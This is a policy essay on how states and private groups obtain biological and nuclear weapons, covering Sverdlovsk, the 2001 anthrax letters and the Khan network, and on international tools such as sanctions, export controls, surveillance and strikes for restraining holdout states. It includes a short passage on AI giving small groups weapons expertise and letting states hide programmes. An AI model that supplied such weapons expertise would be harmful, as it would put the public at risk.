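In early April 1979, a plume of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), after workers failed to replace an air filter during maintenance. People fell ill up to 4 kilometres downwind and animals up to 50 kilometres away, and at least 66 people died, according to *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

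The Soviet state had found the real cause through its own surveillance. Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* cites a retired counterintelligence officer, who said in a 1992 documentary that telephone taps on the laboratory had revealed the technician's mistake over the filter. KGB agents took away medical records. Local health officials spent months seizing and testing meat, though one of them, Romanenko, later recalled that "we all understood that this was utter nonsense".

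Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief of the region, later told an interviewer that he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov had telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production plant. Yeltsin believed the plant had been scrapped until he found out that the laboratories had moved. His account may be self-serving, since he had taken part in the cover-up, but it fits other evidence that the military transferred production to Stepnogorsk.

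Foreign surveillance detected much less. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the first report of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979, through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the defence minister. This was good evidence of an emergency at a military site, but nobody had noticed it at the time, and it did not show what the site was for.

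The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence, and he was unconvinced. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had seen nothing unusual, and much of the testimony from Soviet doctors was second-hand. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after he was able to visit the city in 1992 and a colleague located the victims through interviews. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the plant.

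Even this did not prove that the plant made weapons. Meselson's team estimated that no more than about a gram was released, an amount a defensive laboratory might have held legally, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. Alibek agreed with the experts and described Compound 19 as an industrial producer. In 2016 Sahl and colleagues sequenced anthrax DNA from two victims' preserved tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering, but an ordinary strain can be used in either a vaccine or a bomb.

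Insiders gave the clearest account of the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek reached the United States in 1992. They revealed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme.

The Soviet leadership kept up the deception after Pasechnik left. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of internal documents from that year. In January, the foreign ministry proposed exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials, and the foreign ministry gave way within a day. In May, after British and American protests, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman interprets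 the documents as showing that officials were lying to one another and to their own president. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and banned further work.

The case is evidence against the idea that more domestic monitoring will expose state programmes. The KGB knew about the filter and used its powers to hide the truth. Foreign governments learned most of what they knew from people who left the country, and a High-tech Panopticon would make it much easier to stop people like Pasechnik from leaving.

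### From state laboratories to other hands

Private attackers can also obtain weapons or knowledge from a state programme. An employee may steal from it, an official may sell its research, or the government may arm a group on purpose.

The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in September and October 2001 are the best-known case of suspected theft by an insider. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a former government scientist, who was innocent and won a $5.8 million settlement. It then investigated Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

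The FBI relied partly on genetics. The powder contained several unusual mutants, and the same combination turned up in RMR-1029, a flask in Ivins's charge. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work. It found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in the flask, but thought that the Justice Department had overstated the strength of that evidence and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, which included Ivins's unexplained hours alone in the laboratory at night. He may well have been guilty, but no court tested the evidence.

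If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by a private individual in modern times came from a government laboratory working on defence. Ivins had helped the FBI to analyse one of the letters. Preventive monitoring could help in such cases, because a government has a strong interest in stopping its own employees from stealing. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded that he should never have had a security clearance.

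In the 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took home to Pakistan the designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was running Pakistan's main enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, he and his associates supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in Dubai, Malaysia, Switzerland and elsewhere. Libya also received drawings of a nuclear warhead.

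American and British intelligence had informants in Khan's network and followed it for years. In October 2003 Western officials diverted a ship that was taking centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network collapsed. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted without its approval. He later called himself a scapegoat, and how much the army knew is still disputed. The tight security around his plant was meant to keep spies out, and few people in Pakistan could ask a national hero what he was sending abroad. His known customers were all governments. A network that would sell warhead drawings to Libya might eventually have found other buyers, though a terrorist group would have found it very hard to build and run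 a centrifuge plant.

Libya is also a well-documented case of sponsorship. Muammar Gaddafi's government sent the Irish Republican Army four shiploads of weapons in 1985 and 1986, including large quantities of the explosive Semtex. British and Irish intelligence seem to have missed all four. French customs officers seized a fifth, of about 150 tons, in 1987. Libya was developing chemical weapons around that time, but there is no good evidence that it gave the IRA any.

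Other sponsors have been similarly careful. In a 2013 article, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a state would not give a nuclear bomb to terrorists because it could not expect to remain anonymous. They found that investigators identified the culprits in 36 of 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Few groups have state sponsors, and most of those have only one or two, so suspicion would soon fall on a particular government. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Investigators took almost seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters, and people still argue about whether he was the right one.

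### Current allegations

The United States reports every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department's report (2025) has separate sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the biological weapons treaty. All four belong to the treaty and deny breaking it.

The accusation against North Korea is the most direct. The report, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), describes "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and says the country has had a biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s. South Korea's defence ministry also believes that the North can produce several agents, including anthrax and smallpox. In 2015, after an American analyst argued that a pesticide institute in Pyongyang could make anthrax, North Korea denied it and mockingly invited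 the entire US Congress to see the institute.

In 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States said only that it could not conclude that Russia had met its duty to destroy or convert what it inherited from the Soviet programme, but since 2021 it has accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They accused Russia of breaching both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. The Kremlin rejected this as baseless. A poisoning with a toxin is weak evidence that Russia is preparing to use contagious diseases in war.

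Under President Putin, Russian officials again describe the Soviet programme as purely defensive. In October 2026 a foreign ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed components of biological weapons with Pentagon support, and might still be doing so. *俄外交部：在五角大樓的支持下 在烏克蘭本地研發過生物武器組件* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he cited a statement by Tulsi Gabbard, the former US director of national intelligence, that Washington had funded more than 120 laboratories abroad, over 40 of them in Ukraine. The United States did fund laboratories there, and describes the work as protecting public health and securing old Soviet collections. Funding a laboratory is weak evidence of a weapons programme, and in 2022 the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme in Ukraine.

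The charges against China concern research that could have military uses. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes the 2024 American report, which mentions possible work on toxins, including marine toxins, for military purposes. The 2025 report adds that China's military is using artificial intelligence in such research, according to The Washington Times (2025). China's government rejects the accusations and says that it fully observes the treaty. In 2019, the United States said that Iran had "not abandoned its intention" to research biological agents for offensive purposes. Outsiders can hardly check a claim about intentions. Iran denies it and often points out that it was a victim of Iraqi chemical weapons in the 1980s.

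Most of the evidence behind these reports is secret, so outsiders have little basis for judging them. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme, but in the 1980s it also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that later investigation failed to substantiate. In 2003 it wrongly believed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Of the four states, North Korea and Russia seem the most likely to have offensive programmes. The published evidence on China and Iran is more limited, and would fit either a weapons programme or a secretive defensive one.

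In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called for a mechanism under the treaty to assess scientific advances and examine relevant research, according to Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026). Yet Russia still keeps its own military biological institutes closed to outsiders and makes it a crime to disclose details of the old offensive programme.

### States and small groups compared

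Judging by their record, states look more dangerous than small groups. The Soviet Union had the capacity to make pathogens by the ton. Japan's army attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases in the 1930s and 1940s, killing at least thousands of people. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded group, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and hurt nobody. The anthrax letters killed five people, and that attack probably depended on skills and material from a government laboratory. Governments have also killed far more people by ordinary means than terrorists have, which matters when deciding how much power any monitoring authority should have.

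State programmes are also prone to accidents, because they employ many people over many years. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet military institute caught plague while working on a vaccine, travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms, and infected two others. All three died, and only quick work by the health authorities kept the disease from spreading further. The outbreaks at Aralsk and Sverdlovsk came later. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 and spread around the world was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It probably did not come from weapons work. A small group that works for one year has fewer chances to make a mistake, though it would probably take worse precautions.

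The main argument for worrying more about small groups than about states is that states are easier to deter. A state's enemies can destroy its cities, and its population can catch the diseases it releases. These risks would not restrain members of the apocalyptic residual, but they seem to have influenced Soviet planning. Zilinskas infers that the Soviet military might have used smallpox and plague against American survivors of a nuclear war, when it would have had little left to lose. Many of the weapons scientists he interviewed thought China was a more likely target. He reasons that the planners would have preferred to use an agent against China that did not spread easily from person to person, because China and the Soviet Union shared a long border.

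Deterrence gives a government a reason not to use a weapon, but it does nothing to prevent accidents and little to prevent theft. It may also fail in the circumstances Zilinskas describes, when leaders believe they have already lost everything, or in a crisis like the "safe first strike" scenario, when each side expects the other to attack.

Small groups also deserve attention because potential attackers far outnumber the few capable states. Their numbers have made little difference so far because nearly all of them have lacked the ability to do much harm. The historical record is therefore a fair guide to present risks, but Bostrom's argument concerns a future in which such harm is easy to cause, and the record is a poor guide to that. At present, the larger risk of a biological catastrophe probably comes from states, through an accident or a war that escalates out of control.

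### If AI gives small groups the abilities of states

The balance could change quickly if artificial intelligence supplied the expertise that groups such as Aum lacked. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Leading models have become much more capable since then.

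Suppose again that ten state programmes each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that the world has 8,200 unmonitored private attackers. If each attacker has a one in ten million chance of success per year, together they add less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the states are about twelve times more dangerous. The two risks are equal when each attacker's chance is about one in 820,000. If AI raised that chance to one in 10,000, the private attackers alone would bring the yearly risk to 56 per cent, even if their number and motives stayed the same.

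Surveillance of private people would then become much more valuable, at least if AI companies' safeguards failed and no good defence existed. But a private group would still need the materials, equipment and workspace that a state has, and AI advice does not supply those. Controls on the sale of DNA and laboratory machines might therefore matter more as knowledge became easier to get.

The same technology could also improve states' weapons, and would make it harder to know whom to blame for an attack. If only states can make a certain pathogen, an outbreak would put only a few governments under suspicion. If thousands of people could make it, a government could hope to blame its own attack on one of them, and would have less reason to fear retaliation.

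AI could also make a secret programme harder to expose. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of people to run its programme, and a few of them eventually revealed it. A government that gave most of the research to AI systems might need only a few dozen trusted employees. If it also used AI to monitor those employees, it would need very few human security officers, so fewer people might find out what the laboratory was doing.

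## Pressure, espionage and force against states that stay outside

Governments that monitor their own people can act against a country that refuses to do the same, even without its consent. They can impose legal duties on it through the United Nations, make trade and finance depend on its conduct, stop selling it equipment, spy on it, and in the end bomb or invade it. Such pressure has changed many countries' laws, and force has destroyed some dangerous facilities. But outsiders have seldom been able to monitor continuously what people inside the country are doing, which preventive surveillance requires.

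### Orders from the Security Council

When the UN Security Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, its decisions bind every member state, including those with no vote. The Council had mostly used this power in particular crises, but on 28 September 2001 it made general law by adopting Resolution 1373. The resolution requires all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny safe haven to anyone who finances, plans or commits terrorist acts. A government that knowingly shelters such people therefore breaks international law even if it never signed a treaty on the subject.

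Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, two months after Khan confessed to selling centrifuge technology. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws to stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard the relevant materials and control their borders and exports. A Security Council committee oversees implementation, and WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

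Many states passed laws after resolutions 1373 and 1540. In resolution 1373, the Security Council urged all states to join the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing. Only four had joined before September 2001, and about 190 belong to it now. The 1540 Committee counted 65 states with laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2006, and about 140 in 2011. By 2022 about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the committee at least one report, but North Korea had not.

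It is hard to know how much this has improved safety. The 1540 Committee keeps a matrix for each state, listing the measures it has found under each requirement, but the committee's *1540 Matrices* describes these as "not a tool for measuring compliance". A country can have an entry for its biosecurity law even if it employs no laboratory inspectors.

Resolution 1540 also does little about state programmes. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so most of it doesn't cover a government's own weapons scientists. And if a government ignores the resolution, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a punishment.

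Even so, the Council is probably the quickest legal route to a worldwide duty to monitor. A new resolution would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto, whereas a treaty would need almost two hundred ratifications to bind every state. Several governments, including India's and Pakistan's, objected in 2004 to fifteen states legislating for everybody else. They would presumably object much more strongly to an order to put cameras in people's homes.

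### Access to markets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have weak controls and have agreed to a plan to improve them. The FATF publicly calls on other countries to protect themselves from those on the "black list". Banks then do most of the enforcement. They ask customers in listed countries more questions, charge them more or drop them, because they fear trouble with their own regulators.

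Grey-listing by the FATF can be expensive for a country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. It can also persuade governments to act when other pressure has failed. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. In February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, of terrorist financing. India and the United States had demanded action against him for years, but Pakistani courts had repeatedly released him. Many observers credited the FATF with this result, though the conviction was not for the attacks in Mumbai.

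The process is slow even where the government is rich and cooperative. Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later it had passed a preliminary review but still had to satisfy assessors who would visit the country (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). It left the list on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vietnam stayed on, with a warning about its slow progress (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). If somebody discovered an easy way to make a devastating weapon, other countries might not be able to wait the 28 months that Monaco took.

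Financial pressure is weakest against governments that have already stopped relying on foreign banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) names Iran, North Korea and Burma as the countries currently on the FATF's black list. The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on dealings with Burma. North Korea has tested four nuclear weapons since the FATF began seeking countermeasures against it in 2011.

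Governments may also pass a law without enforcing it. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF found that countries' laws met 76 per cent of its standards, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many governments were still not applying them effectively. A surveillance standard would have the same problem, since a reluctant government could buy the cameras without assigning anyone to monitor them.

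The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its parties to stop trading chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. It also required them to ban imports from those countries of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Barrett has argued that once enough countries had joined, these restrictions made free-riding worse for a country than joining.

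A simple model shows how. Suppose a country's trade in these goods is worth T, a share m of the world market belongs to parties, and compliance costs c. Outside the treaty, the country can trade only with other outsiders, which is worth T(1 − m). Inside, it trades only with parties and pays for compliance, which leaves Tm − c. Joining is better if

m > ½(1 + c/T).

If compliance costs a fifth of what the trade is worth, a country outside the agreement will join when members make up more than 60 per cent of the market. Each new member makes staying outside less attractive, much as in Kunreuther and Heal's account of tipping. But if compliance costs more than the trade is worth, no coalition is large enough to make the country join.

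By September 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The trade ban was only part of the reason. Industry soon found substitutes, and rich countries paid much of the cost for poor ones, both of which made c small. For a democracy that regards total surveillance as intolerable, c would be enormous, so other countries would have to threaten far more than its trade in laboratory equipment, and they would also hurt themselves by doing so.

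Membership did not guarantee compliance either. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose when they should have been falling. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, although China was a party to the treaty. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Foreign scientists could detect the violation because the gas drifted across the border, but a small biological laboratory may give off nothing that anyone abroad could detect in time to prevent harm.

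### Control of scarce supplies

Countries that make specialized equipment can refuse to sell it to holdouts. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with imported ingredients. It now also covers pathogens and biological equipment, including fermenters of 20 litres or more. Members of such groups agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each government then licenses exports under its own law. They also tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another. Controls on advanced AI chips work similarly.

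The best evidence that export controls work comes from large and difficult projects. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on a ballistic missile called Condor II, which relied on European companies. The G7 countries agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of missile technology, and the project had ended by the early 1990s. American diplomatic pressure on Argentina and Egypt also helped end it.

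Centrifuges are a less encouraging case. In a 2014 review of past programmes, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp concluded that many countries had built basic centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help. Denying parts could slow these countries but seldom stopped determined ones. Suppliers may also be outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Libya-bound ship that Western officials diverted carried centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010, partly to comply with resolution 1540.

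North Korea has obtained controlled goods despite some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. When it published photographs of its pesticide institute in 2015, the analyst Melissa Hanham saw modern equipment that she suspected it had imported illicitly. Export controls are most useful while a dangerous technique still depends on a few suppliers, and they become less useful as machines get cheaper and the second-hand market grows.

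### Interception from outside

A government may not search a workshop in another country, but messages from that workshop can pass through computers on the government's own territory. For 18 years the United States relied on this under Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a special court approved the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies could then choose foreign targets they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each, and direct American communications companies to help.

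McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that agencies used the tool to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. According to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information from the tool.

Frequent use of Section 702 does not show that it prevented attacks. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, examined about 50 counterterrorism cases in which Section 702 had played a part. In roughly 30 of them, it had provided the first lead to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. The board had also examined a programme that collected the telephone records of nearly all Americans, and found no case in which those records had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. This suggests that reading the messages of selected foreigners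 was more useful than keeping records of Americans' calls. It doesn't settle how useful a High-tech Panopticon would be, since that would collect far more than telephone records.

Congress allowed Section 702 to expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under an approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing orders run until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do it through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics objected because agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from people abroad, and they wanted major changes, such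 as a warrant requirement.

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a court order for each target when they collect through American companies. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That standard suits known spies better than unknown plotters. Interception wholly overseas mostly falls under a presidential order, which the repeal leaves in force.

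International law on peacetime espionage is unsettled. No treaty bans it as such, and most governments punish foreign spies at home while employing their own abroad. Some lawyers infer from the *Lotus* judgment that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Others think a state infringes another's sovereignty when its agent plants a microphone in a foreign capital, or perhaps when an official breaks into a computer there from a desk at home. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, holds that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method used may be. The experts could not agree on some cases of espionage carried out remotely.

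Privacy law also limits surveillance, and the limits differ between countries, so the members of a coalition of monitoring states would not all have the same powers. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad. A year later the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle, but found that Britain's earlier system had lacked adequate safeguards. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not protect people outside its territory.

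Foreign interception also misses people who meet in person or encrypt their messages well. Even when it works, it provides only a warning, which police in the haven state may ignore.

### Force against people in a haven

The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine extends self-defence to attacks by groups that are not part of any government. If such a group attacks a country, or is about to, from a territory whose government will not or cannot stop it, the doctrine allows the victim to use force there without that government's consent.

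The United States, Britain, Turkey and Israel are among the states that accept this doctrine. In a 2016 survey of governments' statements, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found about ten states that had openly endorsed it and a few more that seemed to. Syria, Venezuela and Cuba rejected it, and Mexico and Brazil have criticized it since. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, has repeatedly opposed any reinterpretation of the right of self-defence. The International Court of Justice has not adopted the doctrine. In a 2005 case between the Congo and Uganda, it left open whether a state may defend itself in this way against irregular forces.

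Even governments that accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would struggle to use it against a country merely because it has no surveillance system, since the doctrine requires an actual or imminent attack. A democracy that refuses cameras but arrests plotters when warned is neither unwilling nor unable to act. The doctrine fits a state that shelters plotters much better, provided that somebody has already found the plot.

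The largest test of force was in Afghanistan. In October 2001 the United States attacked after the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden, and most governments accepted this as self-defence. Al-Qaida lost its camps within months, and force denied it a haven there for as long as foreign troops stayed. But the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, after almost twenty years of war, and the following July an American drone strike killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul.

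A host with nuclear weapons is harder to attack, though not immune. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, which denied involvement, and two weeks later India struck nine sites, including Lashkar-e-Tayyiba's headquarters near Lahore. Indian officials complained that Pakistan had taken no visible action against terrorists on its territory. The two nuclear powers fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. India had damaged some buildings, but it could not occupy the area to see what the group did next.

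### Osirak and the Iraqi bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The Security Council condemned it unanimously. Many people later regarded it as a model of successful prevention because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

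The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2011 article based on Iraqi sources. She argues that before the raid Iraq was interested in weapons but had no well-organized programme to build them. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made misuse hard to hide. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium instead. Dan Reiter, another critic, cites estimates that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and from $400 million to $10 billion.

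Defenders of the raid can answer that a bigger programme is not necessarily a faster one. Iraq had to start again with difficult enrichment methods, and ten years later it still lacked enough material for a bomb. If Osirak had operated through the 1980s and Saddam had eventually expelled the inspectors, he might have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. There is fairly good evidence that the raid increased Iraq's determination to build a bomb, but it is much less clear whether the raid brought one closer.

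The raid made the programme harder to see. The American target list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, according to the US Air Force's own survey. UN inspectors later found more than twenty. For preventive surveillance, twenty hidden sites are worse than one visible reactor, even if the hidden work is slower.

The strike on Syria turned out differently. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. Syria was poorer than Iraq, had depended on North Korean help, and fell into civil war in 2011, so its program may have been easier to stop.

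### The error of 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence that it had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out about 730 inspections in under four months and found no active programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Iraq Body Count project has recorded around 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion.

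Errors are likely whenever real programmes are rare, even if analysts are competent and politicians are honest. Suppose 100 countries stay outside a monitoring system and five have secret weapons programmes. If intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of the real programmes and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other countries, they will on average flag 4.5 countries with programmes and 4.75 without. A coalition that attacked every flagged country would be wrong more than half the time, even with much better intelligence than the United States had in 2002.

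Inspectors can greatly reduce such errors if governments give them time. In Iraq they were right. Saddam had let them in because of the threat of war, so the threat was useful, at least until the invasion.

### Iran since June 2025

Before the war of June 2025, IAEA inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured their output, although Iran had removed some of the agency's cameras. The inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That is close to weapons grade and, by the agency's measure, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

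Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three major nuclear sites there nine days later. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes had delayed the nuclear programme by only months, but the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years.

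IAEA inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran has not told the agency what became of the enriched uranium. The only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026 took place at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

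The agency has also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared the new site at Isfahan one day before the June 2025 war, and according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026), inspectors had still not verified its exact location. The agency said in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

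The two sides disagree about who is to blame. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the agency saw no technical obstacle to a visit. Its director, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. Iran has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose the next target, though this fear also gives it a convenient excuse to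 refuse access.

Whoever is to blame, the strikes left outsiders with less information, as well as destroying Iranian equipment. Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that knowing about a growing stockpile would not have stopped a bomb, and that Iran probably cannot enrich nearly as much uranium as before. But if Iran's leaders still have the material and decide to build a weapon, other governments are now less likely to find out in time.

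### Giving threatened states a reason to arm

The threat of force can discourage a government from building weapons or persuade it that it needs them. Let L be its loss from an attack, C the cost of building a weapon, u the chance of an attack if it stays unarmed, and v the chance if it tries to arm, including the dangerous period before the weapon is ready. Arming looks worthwhile if

(u − v)L > C.

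The table uses L = 100 and C = 10. The probabilities are invented.

| What the government believes | u | v | Expected cost of staying unarmed | Expected cost of arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its enemies attack only countries that arm | 5% | 30% | 5 | 40 |
| Its enemies may well attack anyway | 50% | 30% | 50 | 40 |

A credible promise not to attack unarmed countries is therefore as important as the threat to attack armed ones. Recent history has made that promise harder to believe. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that disarming Libya had been a way of preparing to invade it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it was invaded in 2003, while North Korea has not been invaded since it tested its first bomb in 2006. North Korea's leaders had other reasons for wanting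 the bomb, and their programme began long before these wars, but they have often cited Iraq and Libya to defend it.

A coalition that threatened every country without a surveillance system would raise u for all of them, including those with no interest in weapons. The threat could increase the number of state programmes. A narrower threat, against governments that shelter a known plot, would do less harm because an ordinary holdout could avoid an attack by acting on the warning.

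### One dominant superpower

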